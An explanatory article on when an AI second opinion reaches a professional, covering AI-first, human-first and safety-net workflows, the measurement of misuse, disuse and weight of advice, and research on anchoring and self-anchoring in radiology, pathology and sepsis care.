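# When an AI second opinion should arrive: timing, anchoring and the professional's own first judgement

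## The question, and the three moments of an assisted decision

An AI second opinion is an AI system's own answer to a question that a professional also has to answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, how much of a tissue sample is tumour, or whether a patient is likely to live another two weeks. The professional makes the final decision and is, at least formally, responsible for it. Most research on AI second opinions comes from medicine, though forensic examiners, peer reviewers and judges can also receive them. Although the opinion is called "second", it can reach the professional before the case, alongside it, or only after the professional has committed to an answer. This choice of timing may affect what the professional notices, how much weight each opinion gets, and whether a disagreement between the two is informative.

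### One mammogram, three workflows

Breast screening illustrates the options. In Germany's programme for women aged 50 to 69, a radiographer takes two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of both readers and a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed twelve sites where radiologists could use an AI tool for this reading. Suppose one set of images contains a small cancer that the radiologist would miss on her own, and the tool rates the images highly suspicious.

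In an AI-first workflow, the professional sees the software's output before or while she forms her view. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading mammograms had a score for the whole examination and marks on the images showing the location and score of each finding. A radiologist might open a case, see a high score and a mark on the left breast, and inspect that spot with the mark already there. She records only one answer, so nobody, including her, will know what she would have answered alone. Papers also call this arrangement concurrent, one-step or ex ante.

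In a human-first workflow, she reads the images without the AI's output and records an initial judgement, here "normal". She then sees the same score and mark, and may revise her judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) built such a workflow for veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. The AI's estimates for 33 possible findings stayed hidden until the reader had given a provisional answer and clicked a button.

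A safety-net workflow also begins with an unaided reading, but the software shows nothing unless it disagrees with the recorded judgement. In the German version, an alert appears only when the radiologist has called an examination unsuspicious and the software rates it highly suspicious. The alert points to the suspect region, and she has to review her decision and accept or reject the suggestion.

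For this one woman, human-first and safety-net reading are almost the same. They differ when the radiologist and the software agree. In human-first reading, the radiologist always sees the AI output, so she gets confirmation when it matches her own view. With a safety net, she gets no alert when they agree, and the makers of the German tool set its threshold so that the software would single out only about 1.5% of examinations. She can still infer a little from not getting an alert, because she knows what would have triggered one.

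Real products mix the workflows. The German tool also put a "normal" tag on examinations that a separate model rated as clearly unsuspicious, by design about 60% of all examinations. Radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the images, so for those examinations the tool worked AI-first. A radiologist who saw no tag also knew, before she looked at the images, that the software had not cleared the case, so even the readings covered by the safety net were not quite unaided.

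### Right or wrong at each moment

An assisted decision with a recorded first answer has three moments: the initial judgement, the AI output and the final decision. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, score each one as right (1) or wrong (0) and write the digits in that order, which gives eight possible patterns.

| Pattern | Initial judgement | AI output | Final decision | What happens |
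|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | The professional keeps a right answer that the AI shares |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The professional leaves a right answer that the AI shares |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The professional withstands wrong advice |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | **Misuse**: the professional drops a right answer for wrong advice |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The professional takes a correction |
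| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | **Disuse**: the professional keeps a wrong answer against right advice |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The professional finds the right answer without help from the AI |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Nobody catches the error |

The patterns 110 and 001 look odd because, on a yes-or-no question, they mean the professional abandoned an answer that the AI supported. This can happen, for example, when a second look at the image reveals something new. Where more than two answers are possible, the two opinions may both be wrong and still differ, as when the radiologist diagnoses a cyst, the software labels it a scar, and it is actually a tumour.

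Misuse and disuse are older terms with wider meanings than the table gives them. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used misuse for any overreliance on automation, including failures to monitor it, and disuse for its neglect or underutilisation, which they commonly attributed to false alarms. An operator who ignores a warning light commits disuse in their sense, even without having given the first answer that the table's definitions require. Other authors label the same cells differently; *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, uses "over-reliance" for 100 and "incorrect self-reliance" for 010.

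An AI-first workflow records no unaided answer, so the first digit is blank and the eight patterns shrink to four. When the AI and the final decision are both wrong, many studies call this over-reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that the professional might have made the same error without any AI. Only a record of the unaided answer can show whether the case is 100, which is misuse, or 000, where the advice may have changed nothing.

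Even with all three digits, a count of misuse cases means little without its denominator. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 cases and starts out right while the AI is wrong in 20 of them. If she gives way in 5 of those 20, misuse occurs in 2.5% of all cases but in 25% of those where it could occur. Cabitza and colleagues use the first kind of denominator, dividing their overall score of appropriate reliance by all cases. Casolin and colleagues use the second kind in a measure called relative self-reliance, which divides the number of cases coded 101 by the number coded either 100 or 101 and would be 75% here.

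The coding also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it, so "right" in their data means agreement with colleagues. In screening, it can take years to learn the right answer. A German radiologist who rejected a safety-net alert was wrong to do so if the woman had cancer (010, disuse) and right if the woman did not (101). Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell which was the case, and left that to a follow-up after two to three years.

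### Weight of advice

Right and wrong will do for a diagnosis. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the professional moved. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the initial judgement to the advice that the final decision covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, doctors, nurses and other clinicians in palliative care estimated the chance that a patient would survive two weeks, saw another estimate, then gave a final one. If a doctor starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight she gives the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 40% and 1 if she moved to 60%. A final estimate of 30% moves away from the advice and gives −0.5, while one of 70% overshoots it and gives 1.5.

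The measure comes from psychology experiments in which one person, the "judge", makes an estimate, receives the opinion of an "advisor" and estimates again. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) takes the formula from Harvey and Fischer (1997). *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) applies the measure to advice from algorithms, with tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph.

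Weight of advice is undefined or misleading when the two opinions are close together. A doctor who starts at 60% and receives advice of 60% has no weight of advice, because the denominator is zero. One who starts at 58% and ends at 62% after the same advice has a weight of 2, though she moved only four points. Many researchers, including Logg and colleagues, therefore set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, warn that this clipping may mask the true size of the effect. They also discuss a variant that divides the size of the revision by the sum of that revision and the remaining distance to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the doctor moved towards the advice or away from it. A doctor who goes from 40% to 30% against advice of 60% scores 0.25, the same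 as a colleague who moves a quarter of the way towards it.

How much weight the advice deserves is a separate question. For advice from one randomly chosen person, Logg and colleagues give 0.5 as the general benchmark, since averaging two comparable opinions tends to cancel some of the error in each. A better adviser deserves more weight. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), if people weight each opinion by its perceived precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors), a weight of w implies that they take the advice to be w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. At 0.5 they consider the two equally precise, and at 0.75 they consider the advice three times as precise. A high weight therefore doesn't prove anchoring, the pull of an answer met early on beyond what its value as evidence justifies, because 0.75 is too much for a poor algorithm but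 too little for an excellent one.

Advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues point out that an opinion close to the judge's own can leave the estimate unchanged and still raise the judge's confidence in it.

The formula for weight of advice uses the initial judgement in both the numerator and the denominator, so the weight cannot be calculated in an AI-first workflow, where the doctor sees the advice before making a judgement. Knowing that the advice was 60% and the final answer 50% is not enough. The weight would be 0.5 for a doctor who would have said 40% without the advice, 0.75 for one who would have said 20%, and 0 for one who would have said 50%.

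Researchers have imperfect ways around the gap. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches without AI, then repeat the task two weeks later with the AI's predictions in view. The first session supplies the missing number, but people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, with or without advice, and the formula counts that variation as a response to the AI. Fogliato and colleagues instead assigned professionals to different workflows. This lets researchers compare the groups, but not identify which of the eight patterns any single AI-first case belongs to.

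### Triage, and machines that decide alone

A second opinion requires a professional to look at the case, but AI triage determines which cases a professional sees. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) takes the example of IDx-DR, a device that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Clinics in the United States have mostly used it as a gatekeeper, so a patient with a negative result is not referred to an eye specialist. No professional makes an initial judgement or a final decision about that patient, and a missed disease is therefore neither misuse nor disuse. A patient with a positive result does see the specialist, who starts from the device's result, so for these patients the gatekeeper also serves as an AI-first opinion. The device is a second opinion in Dai and Singh's sense only when the specialist examines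 the patient first and runs it afterwards.

Software can triage cases without showing its answer to the professional. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates a scheme in which the software clears the examinations it confidently rates as normal and sends all the others to a radiologist, who reads them without seeing the software's classification, a score or a mark. The radiologist can still infer from the referral that the software did not clear the case. A safety net then covers the highly suspicious examinations.

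Some designs go further and let the machine decide cases alone, whether positive or negative. In one strategy from *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model reads chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, and passes only those it is uncertain about to a physician. A machine can also replace one of two human readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the images first, and a human second reader could validate, dismiss or add to its marks. This is an AI-first workflow for the second reader, and each woman's images get one human reading instead of two.

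The same software can be used to assist a decision or to automate it. Eisemann and colleagues worked through a fictitious scenario in which every examination tagged "normal" received "normal" as its final result and no radiologist read it. The tag would be identical to the one radiologists saw in their worklists, but nobody could overrule it.

### Two opposed expectations

When the professional does read every case, either order has plausible risks. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, search the rest of the image less carefully, and accept errors she would have avoided alone. Fogliato and colleagues expected this before they ran their experiment. Clinicians seem to share the worry. Dai and Singh cite a survey of 252 Australian eye care professionals who strongly preferred to have AI after the consultation, partly because they feared that a wrong early result would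 lead to missed disease.

Late advice has the opposite problem, because a professional who has finished a case has reasons not to reopen it. Going back takes effort, as resuming an interrupted task does. Fogliato and colleagues also draw on research into sunk costs, the search for confirming evidence, and the regret people feel after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the outcome. These all contribute to self-anchoring, the habit of holding to one's own first judgement more firmly than the evidence justifies. Showing the AI's output at the start avoids the need to reopen the case and lets the professional reason from all the available information.

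The fear about early advice concerns errors coded 100 in the table (though in an AI-first workflow nobody can observe the first digit), and the fear about late advice concerns those coded 010. Changing the order could reduce one kind of error and increase the other, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who tends to be right when the professional and the AI disagree. If a radiologist and a tool disagree on 100 mammograms and the tool is right on 70 of them, a radiologist who always keeps her own answer makes 70 errors and one who always gives way makes 30. A missed cancer and a needless recall are not equally harmful, so the totals alone don't show which policy is better. A radiologist who could tell which 70 the tool had right would do far better than either policy, making no errors on these mammograms.

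## Anchoring on an AI output seen early

The fear that an early AI answer will pull a professional's judgement towards it draws on half a century of research on anchoring. The classic experiments used numbers that had no bearing on the question. An AI's answer is usually informative, so its influence is harder to interpret.

### A wheel of fortune and a multiplication

In the best-known anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

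The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the two estimates were 20 points apart. The gap between the estimates was therefore about 36% of the gap between the anchors, even though the anchors deserved no weight at all. This ratio is a rough equivalent of weight of advice for experiments that compare groups and don't record an initial judgement.

People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimates were 512 for the ascending sequence and 2,250 for the descending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

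### Why an early number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack discuss the idea that people may stop too soon because they settle for the first value that seems acceptable. Suppose a pathologist would find anything between 30% and 50% tumour cells plausible for a piece of tissue. She would stop at 50% if she started from an AI estimate of 70%, but at 30% if she started from 10%.

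This explanation doesn't account well for anchors that seem plausible from the start. An AI estimate of 45% is within the range the pathologist finds plausible, so she has no reason to adjust it, yet experiments find anchoring on plausible values too. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler therefore proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997) and *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). When people consider whether an anchor is right, they look for knowledge that fits it. That knowledge then comes to mind more easily, and they base their own estimate on it. A pathologist who wonders whether 45% is right would look for dense clusters of tumour cells, find some, and have them in mind when she settles on a figure.

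Two results support this second mechanism, in which an anchor brings one-sided evidence to mind. After comparing the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with a number, people who estimated its height shifted their estimates more than people who estimated its width. If only the number mattered, both estimates should shift equally. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also found in 2000 that experts who listed arguments against an anchor moved less towards it.

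Anchoring may involve both insufficient adjustment and selective recall. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* summarises earlier research suggesting that adjustment matters more for anchors people come up with themselves, and selective recall more for anchors that others supply. An AI output comes from outside and usually looks plausible, so selective recall is probably the bigger concern. It is also harder to correct by effort, because the evidence a person would use to adjust is already one-sided. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues cite, warning people that the anchor might distort their estimates, and in which direction, made no difference.

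### Estate agents and judges

Anchoring can affect professionals even when they are judging questions in their own field. In a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, described by Mussweiler and colleagues, estate agents valued a house using a ten-page booklet that contained all the information that normally matters for pricing. The listing price was $65,900 in one version of the booklet, below the house's appraised value, and $83,900 in another, above it. The agents' valuations moved towards whichever price they had seen.

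But sellers usually choose a listing price for a reason, unlike a number from a spun wheel. An agent who doesn't know about the experiment may reasonably treat the price as a clue to something the booklet leaves out. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that such inferences may well explain the result.

A study of judges is harder to explain in this way. Englich and Mussweiler (2001) asked trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, to choose a sentence in a rape case. Some considered a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison and others a demand for 12 months. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. That is a little over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands, about the same share as for the people who watched the wheel. Yet the "prosecutor" was a computer science student, whose opinion on the right sentence should have counted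 for very little. Law students with no experience as judges anchored to a similar degree.

### When moving towards the AI is reasonable

None of this shows that a professional who follows an AI is anchoring. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers often apply the label to people who are just using evidence. He examines two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers used a statistical model to help predict whether students would pass a class.

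In one of them, Rastogi and colleagues told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. They then reversed eight of its 36 predictions in the main task, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds for each student were less likely to follow the reversed predictions than workers with less time. They interpreted this as evidence that time helps people move away from an anchor. Collins replies that the workers may have deferred to the model unless they found a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting from an anchor. Finding such a reason also takes time.

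In the other experiment, a group that worked without the model did better than the assisted groups on the students the model got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as harm from anchoring. Collins points out that the assisted workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the model completely. The assisted groups also did better than the unaided group on the students the model got right. Every change to the procedure that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

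A short calculation shows how reasonable the workers' trust could have been. Suppose a worker knows that she is right 60% of the time on her own, believes the model is right 85% of the time, thinks passing and failing equally likely, and assumes that her errors and the model's are unrelated. When she and the model disagree, the odds that the model is right are

(0.85 / 0.15) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 3.8 to 1,

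or about 79%. She should follow it. With the model's true accuracy of 58%, the same calculation gives 48%, and she should marginally prefer her own answer. Following the model cost her accuracy because the researchers had misled her about it. It doesn't show that she handled the information badly.

Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is too little anchoring. He says algorithms do better than people in most statistical tasks, so people who depart from them tend to make things worse. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports him less than it seems to, because a pair can fall short of its better member when the person ignores good advice or when she follows bad advice despite having been right herself. Many medical systems also perform at about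 the level of the professionals they assist, or do well at one hospital and badly at another, so a doctor can't assume that she should move closer to the AI's answer.

But his main objection still holds. Any movement towards a random number from a wheel of fortune is an error. An AI output can be informative, so only movement beyond what it justifies counts as anchoring.

### Two ways to tell anchoring from updating

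One way to find that excess is to change the order. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs, a person multiplies her starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the images × strength of the AI output

Suppose the odds that a woman has cancer are 1 to 100 before anyone looks at her mammogram. The radiologist sees a shadow that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. The AI flags the mammogram, and among women with such a shadow, a flag is five times as common in those with cancer as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by 10 for the shadow and by 5 for the flag, in either order, gives 50 to 100, a probability of one in three. If radiologists who see the flag first estimate 50% on average, and comparable radiologists who see it last estimate 20%, at least one group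 has weighed the evidence wrongly.

An order effect doesn't show which group misjudged the evidence. The early flag may have swayed the first group too much, or the second group may have held too firmly to what they thought before seeing it. The calculation also assumes that both groups end up with the same evidence. A radiologist who sees a flag first may never look properly at the other breast, so the order can change her answer by leaving her with less evidence to weigh.

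Another way to test for anchoring is to compare the effects of good and bad advice. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's estimates moved towards numbers that had nothing to do with the right answer. If a professional moves as far towards an AI output when it is wrong as when it is right, she seems to be doing little to check it against her own view of the case.

This test has a weakness that follows from Collins's objection. A doctor who knows that an algorithm is right 85% of the time, but not which cases it gets wrong, should give it the same weight every time, even though this will sometimes lead her into error. If wrong advice influences her as much as right advice, that suggests anchoring only if something in the case gave her reason to doubt the AI, such as an estimate of 70% tumour cells for tissue that plainly contains very few. If wrong advice influences her less, that doesn't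 rule out anchoring, because the influence may still be greater than is justified.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Inside Precision Medicine reported on a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists some wrong advice. The 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy was 82% when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

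The drop is very large, but the experiment can't show how much of it was anchoring. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have classified those 12 without one. Ten correct suggestions in a row had also given them a reason to trust the system. Either anchoring or that trust could explain the difference between the groups, since someone who reads mammograms well should give the same advice less weight than a beginner does. The result does show that long experience offers only partial protection.

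Rosbach and colleagues have an unaided answer for every case because their pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells without the AI. The AI was a real system and was accurate on only about half of the images, but it still reduced the experts' error on average. Without a time limit, their mean error was 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI. With ten seconds per image, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI.

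The mean weight of advice was 0.51, on the variant that ignores the direction of movement. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The first estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so the two counted almost equally. They then split the cases by which of the two had been closer to the truth:

| Cases | Coefficient of the expert's first estimate | Coefficient of the AI's estimate |
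|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The experts appeared to do fairly well on the wrong-advice test. They gave bad advice less than half the weight of good advice, though they didn't ignore it.

Part of that difference would probably have appeared even if nobody had looked at the AI, because a second look at an image tends to correct a slip made at the first. No group repeated the task without the AI to show how large this effect was. Suppose the true share is 50%, an expert carelessly estimates 30% in the first session, and the AI's estimate is 52%. When she looks again two weeks later, she may well say something near 50% without the AI's help, but the analysis would count this as movement towards good advice. If her first estimate is 48% and the AI's is 20%, a fresh look may again bring her to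 about 50%, which the analysis would count as resisting bad advice. The 0.74 is therefore likely to be too high as a measure of the AI's influence. The 0.30 is harder to explain by a fresh look, which should have kept the experts near their own first estimates in those cases.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times, so misuse occurred in about 7% of assisted estimates. This is compatible with the fall in average error because the count leaves out much of the benefit, such as when an estimate improves from 90% to 70% and the truth is 65%. Some of the 38 new errors may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

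Time pressure increased the mean weight from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 misuse cases both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. With so few cases, this is suggestive at best, and a countdown on each image only crudely imitates a busy laboratory. More experienced experts relied on the AI slightly less. Experts who felt confident in an assisted estimate had relied on the AI more, though their confidence may have come from seeing that its number was close to theirs.

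The findings on treatment decisions are more complicated. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States descriptions of difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose from a grid of 14 to 16 plans, each combining a way to manage fluids with a way to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand, and the top-rated plans for each patient counted as optimal.

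Some of the physicians saw the single plan that an AI system had linked to the lowest risk of death. They chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. So far this looks like anchoring, or trusting the advice without checking it.

The pattern was different for plans that Sivaraman and colleagues called adjacent, which matched the recommended plan on one side of the grid and were one step away on the other. When the advice was good, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%). The increase under poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was clearly significant. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were also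 far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, though this difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal plan only 31.8% of the time.

Partial movement can therefore be useful when a wrong recommendation is close to a right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues call this movement advice adaptation, and think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move partway towards it. But they recorded no initial judgements. A physician who ended up next to the recommended plan may have started far away and moved closer, or started from the recommendation and moved one step away. The second path is what insufficient adjustment would look like, but the final choices don't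 show which path a physician took. The analysis of adjacent plans was also exploratory. The researchers added it after collecting the data, and it rests on six patients.

### Anchoring and its neighbours

Medical error researchers use several other terms for mistakes that an early AI output can cause. These terms describe different failures, though they overlap in practice.

| Tendency | What goes wrong | Does it need an early answer? | Does it need a machine? |
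|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The judgement stays too close to an answer met early | Yes | No |
| Automation bias | The professional accepts a machine's output with too little checking | No | Yes |
| Confirmation bias | The professional looks for, and favours, evidence for what she already believes | No, any existing belief will do | No |
| Premature closure | The professional stops looking once she has one adequate answer | No, she may find the answer herself | No |

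Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small patch of pneumonia and, higher up, a nodule that may be cancer. The software gives a 90% probability of pneumonia and doesn't flag the nodule. A doctor would have estimated 60% alone, and the software's score justifies raising that only to 70%. If the doctor says 85% after seeing the score, that is anchoring. A doctor who accepts the software's finding after a glance shows automation bias, and would do the same if the output appeared at the end. A doctor who explains away a normal temperature because it doesn't fit pneumonia shows confirmation bias. A doctor who finds the pneumonia, considers the case solved and never checks the upper lung shows premature closure, and could have done so without the software.

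The categories overlap. Selective accessibility explains anchoring by something very like confirmation bias, since the person looks for evidence that fits the anchor. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one part of automation bias and use the same measure, the weight of advice, as a proxy for both, so their figure of 0.51 can't separate the two. Experiments could separate them by changing one thing at a time. Early timing caused the errors if they disappear when the same output arrives after the doctor has answered, and trust in the machine caused them if they disappear when researchers attribute the output to a junior colleague.

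### What an early output changes along the way

An early AI output can affect each part of a professional's decision process, starting with where they look. The pathologists in Rosbach's study, for instance, could see which cells the software had marked. Such a mark can draw attention to something the pathologist would have missed, but it can also draw attention away from other parts of the image that need it. Accuracy figures don't show which happened. Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that his team planned to use eye-tracking next to better understand how radiologists reach their decisions with AI.

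The output can also affect how the professional interprets what she sees, for example when a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. The correct figure depends on the number of cells, but tumour cells are often much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so a sample can look more cancerous than it is. A pathologist who has learned to distrust that impression might correct for it when working alone. If she has just seen an AI estimate of 70%, the same impression seems to confirm it. Selective accessibility would have its strongest effect on ambiguous evidence like this.

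When a decision has many possible answers, an early AI output affects which of them come to mind. In the sepsis study, unaided physicians between them chose an average of nearly eight different plans per patient. When the AI named one plan, the share of decisions in its favour more than tripled. Naming plans to avoid could remove good ones from consideration. When the AI wrongly listed a good plan as one to avoid, physicians chose the listed plans in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% among those without advice. A few physicians, however, said the AI had suggested alternatives they had not thought of.

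Finally, an early output can affect when a professional stops searching. When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, for example, the software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and an examiner compares them with the print. The examiner makes the identification, but the ranking is still a form of AI-first advice. She expects the top candidate to match, so she may accept a merely similar print too easily, or look only briefly at a true match ranked twelfth. An early output can also prolong the search. One physician in the sepsis study spent more time thinking about the patient because it felt as though "someone else was watching over me".

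When software writes the first version of a radiology report or a reply to a patient, the professional starts from a complete answer, including its structure, wording and omissions. Research on anchoring suggests that people adjust too little from a starting point, so she will probably correct what is plainly wrong but leave much that is merely acceptable. Omissions should be the hardest errors to catch, because a missing finding leaves nothing on the page to disagree with. The number of edits is a poor measure of her independence, since a doctor may rewrite half the sentences and still keep the draft's diagnosis, or may change nothing because she read the images carefully and agreed.

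## The professional's own first judgement as an anchor

People can anchor on their own answers as well as on a machine's. The students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers anchored on their own unfinished work. Similarly, a radiologist who has just recorded "normal" may adjust too little if the AI then flags the mammogram as suspicious. This self-anchoring is the main argument against a human-first workflow. But if forming a judgement is enough to cause it, even without recording one, an AI-first workflow may not prevent it, because the professional may still form her own impression.

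### Judges and advisors

Psychologists were studying the timing of advice well before hospitals had AI tools. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, varied whether a "judge" received advice before or after making her own choice. The judge alone is responsible for the final answer, as a radiologist is, and the advisor only recommends. In most later studies, the judge forms an opinion before the advice arrives, as Treffenstädt (2017) notes in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*. Much of what psychologists know about advice therefore comes from human-first workflows, without an advice-first group for comparison.

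People in these experiments usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. Soll and Larrick (2009) put the typical weight of advice at about 0.3, below the 0.5 benchmark. Treffenstädt calls the discount one of the most robust findings in the field, citing a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), *Advice taking and decision-making*. Both novices and experts discount advice. Treffenstädt also cites a 1995 study by Lim and O'Connor in which people discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they got feedback on the outcomes.

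Giving advice little weight is a mistake only if it deserved more. *Context of advice* points out that the advisors in many experiments are experts, so even weighting their advice equally with one's own judgement gives it too little. Where researchers can work out the right weight, people tend to fall short of it. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* counters that trusting too easily can do serious harm outside the laboratory, so a habit of caution may serve participants well overall. This is a fair defence of the habit in general, but a weaker one for a radiologist whose own hospital has tested the tool and found it to be as good as she is.

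Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors' reputations form quickly and that a good one is easier to lose than to gain. If the same is true of software, one conspicuous mistake could make a professional discount its advice for a long time.

### With and without a recorded answer

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether people would use advice better if they had no opinion of their own. In the first of three experiments, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group gave an estimate, saw the estimates of five randomly chosen people, and estimated again. The other group saw only a letter, such as "D", in place of each food's name, and had to base their estimate on those of six other people.

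The students who knew the food missed by an average of 91 calories at first and 76 after the advice. Those who didn't know it missed by only 66. The informed students left their first answer unchanged in 52.5% of cases. The informed students had six opinions available, counting their own, but did only about as well as a plain average of two random opinions. A plain average of all six would have missed by 55.

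In the second experiment, nobody recorded a first estimate. One group saw the name of the food and six estimates together, and missed by 76. The group without the name again missed by 66. So students who saw the name did no better when they hadn't recorded an estimate first. This compares different students in two experiments, but it suggests that those who saw the name formed an opinion anyway and favoured advice close to it.

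This weakens the case for concurrent AI as a cure for self-anchoring. A radiologist who opens a mammogram with the AI's score beside it is in much the same position as the informed students in the second experiment. She may form an impression within seconds and discount a score that contradicts it.

Showing the advice first, on its own, did help. In the third experiment, one group estimated from five people's opinions alone, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed their estimates about 80% of the time and ended with an average error of 66, compared with 78 for students who received the name and the advice together. Learning the name raised this group's confidence from 44% to 60% without making them more accurate.

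The students lost little by ignoring their own knowledge because the advisors knew as much about calories as they did. A radiologist who judged from the AI's score before opening the image would briefly be setting aside much better evidence than the name of a food. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgement is less useful for someone who has more expertise than her advisors, but they expect their result to extend from numbers to categories, such as diagnoses. They cite a 2003 experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first chosen one of three options made poorer use of other people's opinions.

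### Why people hold on to a first answer

Yaniv and Kleinberger think people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion and not the advisor's. A radiologist who has recorded "normal" remembers that the tissue looked symmetrical and that last year's images looked the same. The software gives her a score and a box around one spot. She has some grounds for preferring the judgement whose reasons she can inspect, though the software's hidden reasons may be better. If this account is right, people who know more should discount advice more, since they have more reasons of their own. Ilan Yaniv found this in *Receiving other people's advice* (2004). Expertise may therefore not protect professionals from anchoring on their own first judgement.

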